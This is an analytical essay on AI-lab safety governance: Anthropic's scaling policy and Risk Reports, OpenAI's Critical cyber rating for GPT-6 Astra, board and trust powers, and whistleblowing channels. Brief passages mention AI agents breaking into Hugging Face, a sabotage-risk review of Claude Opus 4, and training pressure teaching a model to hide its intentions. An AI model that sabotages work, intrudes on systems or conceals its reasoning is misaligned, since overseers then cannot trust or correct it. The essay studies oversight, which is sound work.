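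Anthropic gave up its requirement to complete a Capability Report and share it with the Board and the Trust before releasing a newly assessed model. Thezvi objects that version 3 has no such requirement, and that models come out roughly every two months while reports can be six months apart. For example, if Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 June that describes its models as of 2 May, a model launched on 5 May may not appear in a Risk Report until 1 December, almost seven months after its launch.

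Off-cycle updates partly close this gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. But system cards count as public analysis. If Anthropic released five models in a row, each with a system card and each only slightly more capable than the last, none would need an update, even if the fifth was far more capable than the first. The next regular report would have to address the combined increase, but by then the models would have been on sale for months.

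The two versions therefore have different strengths under the five tests. Version 2 had the better trigger, because failure to make the case led to named safeguards, whereas a finding of high risk in version 3 mainly leads to more explanation and sometimes to a vote by the Board and the Trust. But under version 3, outsiders see more of the company's reasoning, and there is a fuller record in which Anthropic has to revisit its previous statements.

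### OpenAI's reports and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendations on two documents with almost the same names as Anthropic's old ones. Staff summarise the tests on a model in a Capabilities Report, and the group may ask for deeper testing. If the model has reached High capability, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, what protections are in place, how well they work and what risk remains. Each report covers a particular model, so it can still be written before that model's release.

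OpenAI has also acted on suspicion alone. In February 2026 it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. Seven months later it made a much more serious determination about GPT-6 Astra. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

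On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and Reuters reported that the company had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its tighter controls. On 1 September, in its post on the path to Astra, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later.

The determination changed who could use Astra and what they could do with it. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access to them through a separate programme for vetted users.

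It had much less effect on the timing. The release began 27 days after OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level. The framework also contained a stronger promise for such models: OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's pause was narrower, covering only work that did not meet tighter controls. It may still have satisfied the promise if those controls met a Critical standard, but OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

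OpenAI gave its highest danger rating, critical, to the hacking ability of a model it was about to sell, which a company seeking only a convenient conclusion would have avoided. The rating hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company could respond by restricting one kind of use, and the rating also shows customers how powerful the model is. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, so a lower rating would have been hard to defend. Anthropic would have gained less and risked more by finding that Opus 4.6 could replace its researchers, because filtering customers' questions does not reduce the risk from that ability.

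### Environmental impact statements

The closest precedent for these reports is the environmental impact statement, in which the National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to describe a project's effects and alternatives. An agency publishes a draft, invites comments, answers them in the final version and only then decides on the project.

The Supreme Court settled how far this duty goes in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort that threatened mule deer at Sandy Butte, Washington. A lower court held that the Service also needed a complete plan to limit the harm. The justices unanimously disagreed, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and said the Service would not have broken the act by deciding that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd. Similarly,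 Anthropic must give reasons for the risk-benefit determination in its Risk Report but may choose any outcome.

The act has nevertheless changed decisions. In 1971 a federal appeals court said in *Calvert Cliffs'* that the Atomic Energy Commission had made "a mockery of the Act" by keeping its licensing boards from considering environmental questions unless somebody raised them. The Commission had to rewrite its rules, and reactor licensing largely stopped for about a year and a half. Two decades later James Watkins, the energy secretary, told a House committee "thank God for NEPA", because the review had kept his department from rushing into the wrong technology for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons.

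The evidence on ordinary projects is more mixed. *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor's study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, found that the statements had the most influence where an agency employed its own environmental analysts and outsiders could challenge its work. Either condition alone had less effect. A 1997 review by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality credited the act with making agencies look seriously at the consequences of their actions, but also found that some agencies treated the statements as an end in themselves or consulted the public after they had in effect decided.

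The forecasts were often poor. Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher (1987) compared 239 forecasts from the impact statements of 29 projects with what had happened. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate. Few were clearly wrong either, mostly because so many were too vague to be proved wrong. Forecasts in a Risk Report can also be too vague to test, since "very low but not negligible" would be compatible with almost any outcome short of a disaster.

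None of this research can show what agencies would have built without the act, and the best-known cases drew attention because something changed. But in the successes, somebody outside the agency could object before the decision was final, and a court could make the agency start again. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports after it has approved them, often when the models are already on sale.

### Writing towards the conclusion

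The general argument against procedures without fixed limits assumes that staff can always write a justification that satisfies them when enough is at stake. Thezvi calls the result a "self-convincing safety case". People can produce one without being dishonest. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and misjudged the fire hazard that probably destroyed the plane.

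The Opus 4.6 survey has a milder form of the same fault. Anthropic told respondents what the survey was for, gave them no way to answer "very unlikely", and followed up only with those who gave the inconvenient answer. A better survey would probably have led Anthropic to the same conclusion, since METR reached it by other means. But if the model had been dangerous, this survey might well have missed the danger.

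People can check a written argument and later use it against whoever wrote it. Haddon-Cave could trace errors in the Nimrod safety case to particular organisations and named individuals because they had put their assumptions on paper. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that five people had first answered differently, and had then given METR the questions. After METR objected to the claim about all 16 participants, Anthropic was expected to correct it. An unwritten decision that the model was safe would have left nothing to correct. A fixed test would also have relied on judgement, because somebody has to choose the test, and by February 2026 most of the available tests were too easy for the model.

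The reply is right about accuracy, but whether checking can change a decision depends on when it happens. Haddon-Cave read the safety case after the crash. METR finished its review on 27 April, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced its determination, when Opus 4.6 had long been on sale. A better survey will make the next determination more reliable, and the prospect of another review may make its authors more careful. But to change the current decision, a critical reader has to see the report while the launch can still be stopped, and have the authority to stop it. In version 2, Anthropic at least promised to give the report to the Board and the Trust by then.

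## Notifying the board and the trust

Directors can have four kinds of power over a safety decision. Executives may have to tell them about it afterwards, consult them beforehand, or get their approval, and the directors may be able to dismiss executives who decide badly. Companies call all of these board oversight. Suppose a developer launches a model without its test results. If the directors find out two days later, they can ask the company to withdraw the model, but customers will already be using it. If the launch had required their approval, they could have stopped it.

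Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic mostly has to tell its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) what it has decided.

| Power | Board of Directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hears about decisions | Risk Reports after the executives approve them; Frontier Safety Roadmap; quarterly updates on noncompliance | Risk Reports after the executives approve them; Frontier Safety Roadmap; regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards |
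| Is consulted | Choice of outside reviewers | Changes to the RSP |
| Approves | Changes to the RSP; Risk Reports in which marginal risk plays a major role | Choice of outside reviewers; Risk Reports in which marginal risk plays a major role |
| Removes executives | Nothing in the RSP, but boards normally can under company law | No, though it can remove directors it elected |

Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved a Risk Report, they must "promptly" share their decision, the report and the staff's internal feedback with the Board and the Trust, though Anthropic sets no specific deadline. The feedback is valuable because it lets directors read the objections as well as the conclusions. But the two executives have already decided by then, so acting on an objection means overruling them.

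The Board has more power than the table suggests. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and under Delaware law a company's board directs its business. The directors could therefore demand to see any report before a launch, or forbid the launch, whether or not the RSP mentions it. The Trust has no general authority of this kind. The RSP gives it a say over particular models, and the company's charter gives it a say over who sits on the Board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter, as of early October 2026, also entitled the Trust to advance notice of a few drastic steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

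### When the Board and the Trust must approve

Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Suppose a new model would raise the yearly chance of a serious biological attack by one percentage point if nobody else sold anything like it. This is its absolute risk. But two competitors already sell similar models, and attackers whom Anthropic turned away would use those instead. Withholding the new model would therefore lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, which is its marginal risk.

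The argument can be correct, and a company that ignored it might give up a lot of useful work for almost no gain in safety. But if all three companies rely on it, they all keep selling, and the full point of risk that they could remove by stopping together remains. Anthropic defines the analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and whether those risks are unavoidable depends partly on whether competitors would follow if Anthropic stopped.

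Anthropic rightly requires both the Board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. Read literally, this rule lets either body block the decision. That is the strongest power the RSP gives the Trust.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the comparison with competitors' models played a major role. Presumably the RSO and the chief executive decide, although the rule would reduce their authority. They could approve either of two reports on the same model. In the first, the risk is high but competitors' models pose it anyway. The Board and the Trust must then vote. In the second, Anthropic's safeguards make the risk acceptable, and competitors' models would give attackers similar help anyway. An honest executive could believe either report, but the second would be less trouble because it does not obviously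 rest on the comparison and so might not need a vote.

The executives also have money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives prospectus figures showing that Jared Kaplan, the last person known to hold the RSO post, had about 242 million shares, including certain options and stock awards. Those shares would be worth about $17 billion at $70 each, the bottom of the November price range.

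At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and any of them could point out that the decision rested mainly on the argument about competitors. The Trust might also anticipate that argument from its regular briefings. But neither employees nor trustees can force a vote under the rule. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who ensures that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds, and how it would resolve a disagreement between management, the Board and the Trust. The RSP does not answer either question.

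Under the policy, the Trust can decide alone that a report redacts too much. If the same rule applied to marginal risk, the Trust could insist on a vote. This would only work if the Trust saw the report before the executives acted on it, so the order of the steps would also have to change.

### The Trust's record as a check

When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Three months earlier, version 3.2 of the RSP had given the Trust regular briefings and powers over outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Before that, the RSP gave it little more than copies of reports, consultation on amendments and a vote on marginal risk.

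These powers help the trustees get information. Most trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere, and an outside review gives them expertise they lack. But Anthropic does not have to hold a model back during a review, and the review can be private. If a reviewer told the trustees in confidence that a model was dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade management or the Board to act.

Critics have long doubted that the Trust would do much. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that in December 2023 the Trust elected one of the five directors and was due to elect three eventually. Critics later complained that it had still appointed only one director when it could have appointed three. They also noted that it was down to three trustees, none with technical expertise in AI.

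By October 2026 the Board had seven seats, and the Trust was entitled to fill four. According to loops, Jay Kreps resigned in May and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months the Trust lacked the majority that is supposed to be its main power, and no rule required it to fill the seat quickly.

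The Trust has also been filling its own vacancies. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He joined Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*). That left one seat empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

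That seems right, but it is less serious than it sounds. The trustees don't need to understand biology to notice when a developer uses its competitors to excuse a high risk, and a former central banker has experience of making unpopular decisions. They would struggle more with a report like the one on Claude Opus 4.6, where the weakness was in how Anthropic had designed a survey.

### What the share offering changed

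Until late October 2026 the public could not read the rules that govern the Trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reported that the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Four days later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and attached the trust agreement.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) confirms that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors through Class T stock, a special class with no economic rights. But Sharma found that one of the Trust's seats has additional approval requirements. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-edited version of a CTV News report, the Trust elects three directors on its own and other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the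 seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the Board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

If this account is accurate, the Trust needs the founders' cooperation to get its majority. The committee could, for example, reject a safety researcher who had publicly called for Anthropic to stop training larger models, and the Trust would again have chosen three of six directors. The rule does give a seventh director some protection once approved, since neither the Trust nor the committee could remove that person alone.

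The first confidential draft of the filing had no founder share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added the share, which carries the founders' 50.1% of the votes and has no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree, it votes in proportion to everybody else's shares. These arrangements remained in the amended filing of 10 November, Observer reports.

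The Trust has always been subject to override. In 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). On thezvi's reading of the new filing, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

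The founders may protect the company's mission better than ordinary investors would, and many investors would probably like the Trust to have less power. But the founders include the chief executive and both people known to have served as RSO. A check on their decisions is weaker if they can help choose or overrule the people who do the checking.

Anthropic's Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back five days later after pressure from staff and from Microsoft, the main investor. Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He added that directors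 chosen by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also weigh the public interest, and they could probably defend dismissing a profitable chief executive on safety grounds. But Israel was reassuring investors that the Board would be unlikely to try.

Rejecting a launch would also be expensive. Observer reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. If the payments were spread evenly, about $17 billion would fall due during those 90 days. Anthropic could afford the delay, since it would still be earning money from its existing models and thezvi puts its cash at $131 billion. The directors would find it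 easier to insist on a delay if they had seen that calculation beforehand. In 2024, however, Anthropic removed from the RSP its promise to plan its finances for a pause.

The Board now has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. Drug companies need outside approval before they can sell a product, which may make Narasimhan more comfortable with delay than most chief executives. Sharma says the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. The committee has no approval role under the RSP.

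### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger power on paper. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own framework would allow the release. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and a few months later made it independent of management under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee took its present form in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, under conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee now belongs to the Foundation.

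Under those conditions, Kolter attends the business's board meetings as an observer, not a director. The Foundation appoints and can remove the business's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests.

The committee can step in without showing that a report relied on any particular argument, so OpenAI's executives cannot avoid its intervention by describing a risk differently. But a model's release goes ahead unless the committee objects. The committee gets most of its information from management, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. There is no well-documented case of the committee halting a release, and it is unclear whether it played any part in the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

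### What reading a report does to a director

Regular reports can change what directors do because they affect what directors can be sued for. Delaware's rules come from suits that stockholders bring on a company's behalf, usually after something has gone badly wrong. In *Caremark* (1996), a health care company had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors, and stockholders blamed the directors for failing to notice. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

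In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule that directors are liable if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Both count as bad faith, so a company cannot excuse its directors from liability in advance, though it can for carelessness.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to a risk that could destroy the business. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. It recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. A stockholder sued after obtaining the board's minutes and finding no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers had to report on it. Managers had known about contamination for years, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board.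 Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the directors on operations. The court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The parties later settled for $60 million.

Catastrophic risk is at least as central to Anthropic, whose legal purpose is to develop AI responsibly, as food safety was to Blue Bell. Anthropic's directors are much better protected than Blue Bell's against a claim that they had no reporting system, because they have a committee, Risk Reports and quarterly updates on noncompliance. But these also make it harder for them to plead ignorance. In *Clovis* (2019), the Delaware Court of Chancery let a suit proceed against directors of a drug company who had allegedly ignored repeated signs that managers were misreporting a cancer trial. If a Risk Report reaches Anthropic's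 directors with a scientist's note that the tests missed something, and the minutes show that nobody raised it, a plaintiff has the beginnings of a case. A careful director would therefore ask about the note, and the executives, expecting the question, would want an answer ready.

The rule punishes bad faith, so directors who discuss the scientist's objection and then go ahead are probably safe, even if they turn out to be wrong. Delaware judges have also mostly applied it to companies that broke the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a huge hack, partly because the company had not broken any cybersecurity law. Breaching a voluntary policy like the RSP is not illegal in itself. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, not to the people its product hurt.

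The same report has less legal effect on the trustees, because *Caremark* duties apply to directors and, since a 2023 decision involving McDonald's, to officers. The trustees are accountable under the trust agreement, which the company, the trustees and the holders of the founders' share can each enforce. According to Sharma, an outside investor or group can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. At the valuation in the share offering, that stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars.

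## Internal reporting of noncompliance

Anthropic's directors mostly learn about safety decisions from the executives who made them. An employee who knows that the company has broken its own rules could give the directors a second account, but only if there is a way to report it and whoever receives the report passes it on. Anthropic promised an anonymous reporting process in the first version of its safety policy and had one running by 2024.

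The process covers noncompliance with the RSP, whether or not it raised any risk. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous but accepts that Anthropic followed the RSP would have to raise the concern another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's grading of AI companies, lists three main channels through which Anthropic's staff could report AI safety concerns.

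The channel's usefulness depends on what the rules require. Under version 2, an employee who saw Anthropic release a newly assessed model before the Board had its Capability Report could have reported a clear breach. Under version 3.4, the same release breaks no rule. She could still report that a Risk Report was misleading, or that executives had relied heavily on comparison with competitors without asking the Board and the Trust to vote.

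### Following one report

Suppose a Risk Report describes automated monitors that check what AI agents do on all of Anthropic's internal systems, and an engineer finds that one research cluster has been exempt for three months. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must either keep its practice consistent with such a description or track and report noteworthy departures. If nobody recorded this one, she has good grounds to report noncompliance.

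She would probably start by asking a question. An Anthropic employee who described the system in 2024 said that in practice they would post in whichever internal chat channel seemed right, and that colleagues occasionally did this when they just wanted to check something. Asking is often the best way to fix a mistake. The person who runs the cluster might reply within the hour and switch the monitors on. But there may then be no report for the Board to hear about.

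Anthropic employees who want to report anonymously can use a platform run by an outside company. As one employee described it, a link on Anthropic's internal network led to a two-page policy, which linked to the platform. Anyone with the address could open the platform, so employees could use their own laptops or report after leaving the company. They could describe the problem, attach documents, and receive a random password for logging in later to answer questions without giving their names. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) identifies the provider as NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for many large employers. The paper is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

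Even if a password hides a reporter's name, what she knows may identify her. An objection to a redacted passage in a Risk Report could have come from any of the 200 or more employees who see the full text, but a report about how the exempt cluster is set up could have come from perhaps five people. The employee acknowledged this problem in 2024 and said the company could do little about it beyond its promises not to retaliate.

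A report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) unless the person who files it chooses another recipient. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates the report, and document both the report and its findings. The RSP sets no deadline and does not specify who investigates, so the recipient presumably decides.

| Anthropic's finding | What the Board receives | What the public receives |
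|---|---|---|
| Not substantiated | Mention in a quarterly update | Nothing required |
| Substantiated, no material safety risk | Mention in a quarterly update | Nothing required |
| Substantiated, with a material safety risk | Prompt notice, as well as the quarterly update | Notice if Anthropic chooses to give it |

The quarterly updates are the best part of this arrangement because they include reports that the company has dismissed. A director who sees that Anthropic rejected four complaints about the same team can ask why. But if the engineer files a report the day after an update, the directors may not learn of it for three months. Anthropic has to notify them promptly only after it has decided both that the report is true and that the risk is material, so a serious allegation that staff are still investigating does not qualify. The Trust does not have to receive the updates or the prompt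 notices, though the directors it elects will.

The public might still learn of the gap from the next Risk Report, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed breaches of its own in October 2024. But under the reporting clause, Anthropic only "may" give public notice, so it could stay silent without breaching the clause.

The RSP also does not require Anthropic to delay a launch while somebody looks into a report that the launch will breach the policy. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, American regulators required offshore oil operators to give every worker the authority to stop a job that poses an imminent danger. Letting any of several thousand employees stop a model launch would invite abuse. Anthropic could more reasonably hold a launch until a recipient outside the chain of command had read the report, which might take a day.

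### Reports about the people in charge

The RSO approves the decisions that employees are most likely to complain about, so it matters who else can receive their complaints. Anthropic has changed these alternative recipients twice since the employee's account.

| | As an employee described it in 2024 | Policy of 4 December 2025 | RSP version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipient | RSO | RSO | RSO is one of several options |
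| Alternative | Board of Directors, with Daniela Amodei as the contact | President of Anthropic, if the report concerns the RSO | At least one executive who does not report to the RSO |
| If the RSO's conduct is in question | Same alternative | President | At least one recipient is a Board member |

The first two arrangements led to the same person, because the president is Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. People discussing the system in 2024 said they would want to be able to report to a director other than the two Amodeis, in case their concern was about the chief executive. The employee replied that they would be comfortable raising almost anything with either Amodei, but agreed that the option made sense and promised to suggest it. According to AIWI, the December 2025 policy still did not include it.

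Anthropic gave staff a revised policy in February 2026, the month version 3.0 took effect, and published it in March. The revision mainly changes how the December text treated informal inquiries and adds recipients for reports. Both changes address weaknesses. The rule on informal inquiries affects how many of the questions staff ask in chat channels are recorded, and the added recipients mean that an employee who distrusts the RSO no longer has to rely on one other person.

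The new wording still leaves a gap for complaints about top executives. Daniela Amodei is both president and a director, so the clause would allow her to be the Board member who receives a complaint about the RSO. It also has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive, and an executive who does not report to the RSO quite likely reports to the chief executive. Naming one of the directors elected by the Trust as a standing recipient would fix this with little effort. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who sit on the Board's safety and risk committee, would be obvious candidates.

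The December policy is "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members", but AIWI read it as also covering research partners and organisations that evaluate models. If that is right, the wider coverage is useful, because an outside laboratory still testing a model will know before most employees that it was launched before the tests were finished.

### Retaliation and non-disparagement

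In half a sentence of version 3.4, Anthropic promises to protect people who report noncompliance against retaliation. The separate policy goes further and treats raising an RSP concern internally as a legally protected activity. AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. This matters because most breaches of a voluntary policy are not illegal, and laws against retaliation usually protect people who report illegal conduct.

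Employees may be unable to enforce a company's own promises in court. AIWI says that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they say so and the employment contract does not disclaim those rights, but that American contracts commonly disclaim them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most of OpenAI's staff can be dismissed at any time and could then lose valuable future payouts. Anthropic's staff are also paid partly in shares that they earn over several years.

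A well-known dispute about retaliation at an AI company involves Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. He said he had sent the board a memo about weak security and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and neither could an employee deciding whether to write a similar memo.

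AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that about 75% of people with successful cases had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If 75% of all reporters went to their employer first, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as others. But people whose cases succeed are a small and unusual group, and some difference is inevitable because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about. The figures are therefore good evidence that internal reporting carries a risk, but they are a poor guide to its size.

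Limits on what former employees may say are a separate problem. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the requirement and released most former staff from it.

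Anthropic was also accused on a public forum of using such agreements. Sam McCandlish, its RSO at the time, confirmed in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed one.

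Three months later, version 2.0 of the RSP made most of this a commitment, which version 3.4 keeps. Anthropic may not impose non-disparagement terms on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. It may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause cannot stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that it exists. Disclosure matters because outsiders can take some comfort from former employees' silence only if they know those employees were free to speak.

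These terms do not release anyone from confidentiality. OpenAI (2026) says that it and other companies in the industry distinguish between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. A former engineer could therefore say publicly that she thought the monitoring was inadequate, but she might be sued for publishing the configuration files that prove it. The company could deny her account without releasing the files. This makes the internal channel more important, since it is the only place where she can attach the evidence.

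### Channels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about its internal reporting channels than any other developer. It opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, a month before the dispute over its exit agreements. That October, it became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, a three-page document. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbids staff from trying to identify anyone who reports anonymously and provides for some kinds of complaint to go directly to the board's audit committee.

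The January 2026 revision of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers anything that might break a law or a company policy, or create a serious risk to health or safety, so employees can report a concern without showing that the company breached its safety framework. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the policy's separate category for AI safety, which includes violations of the Preparedness Framework. These concerns go to subject experts and senior leaders for review and may reach the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases.

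AIWI also notes that the policy has no appeal process, no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and no commitment to report regularly to the board on how people use the system. The teams that handle complaints include OpenAI's lawyers, whose job is to protect the company. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the earlier policy, and it judged that the revision at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, but OpenAI said it was already rewriting the text.

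OpenAI's policy is better for people who report problems, because it tells them when they will hear back and lets them raise almost any safety problem. Anthropic's policy keeps directors better informed, because they receive a quarterly update on every report of potential noncompliance. Either company could adopt the other's best clauses.

According to AIWI, Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Google's public code of conduct explains how employees can raise concerns and prohibits retaliation, but it applies to the whole company and does not describe how Google would handle a report that a release had breached the Frontier Safety Framework.

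### Counts, outcomes and evidence from other companies

No leading AI developer is known to publish regular figures on how many reports of noncompliance it receives or what it does about them. The closest thing is one sentence in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the assessment or on anything it relied on, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the safeguards against them. This is the company's own account, and it covers only sabotage.

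A count of zero is hard to interpret, because there may have been nothing to report, staff may have raised problems in chat channels instead, or they may not have trusted the system. Anthropic had also told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistaken answer did not breach the RSP, but it came to light through a reviewer's question, not an employee's report.

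The best evidence on whether internal reporting does any good comes from the records of NAVEX, the company that runs Anthropic's reporting platform. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX's records of reports by employees of American public companies to compare how heavily staff used each system with the company's later lawsuits and fines. In a 2018 summary of the work, based on 1.2 million reports from more than 900 companies, they found that a one standard deviation increase in use (roughly from the middle of the range to the top sixth) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

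A company with many internal reports is not usually in worse trouble than its peers. Stubben and Welch think this is because reports let managers fix problems early. But well-run companies may encourage people to speak up and also break fewer rules for other reasons, and statistical controls cannot fully rule this out. Lawsuits are also an indirect measure of conduct, because a company that hears a complaint first can settle it quietly. The findings still give directors a reason to worry about a lack of reports. Across NAVEX's customers, the typical rate is about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, on all subjects, so a company of 2,500 people would expect nearly 40. Only a few of these would concern a safety framework, but if none did for several years, a director should ask whether staff know the channel exists.

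Hotlines can also fail. In *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested the hotlines of about 250 companies by submitting inquiries about possible misconduct. About a fifth of the companies had obstacles to reporting. Anthropic could run the same test on itself. Its December 2025 policy promises to "measure and verify compliance" through monitoring and internal and external reviews, and AIWI knew of no other leading developer that had publicly made such a commitment. If Anthropic also published the results, including the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and how many it substantiated, outsiders could begin to judge whether staff trust the system.

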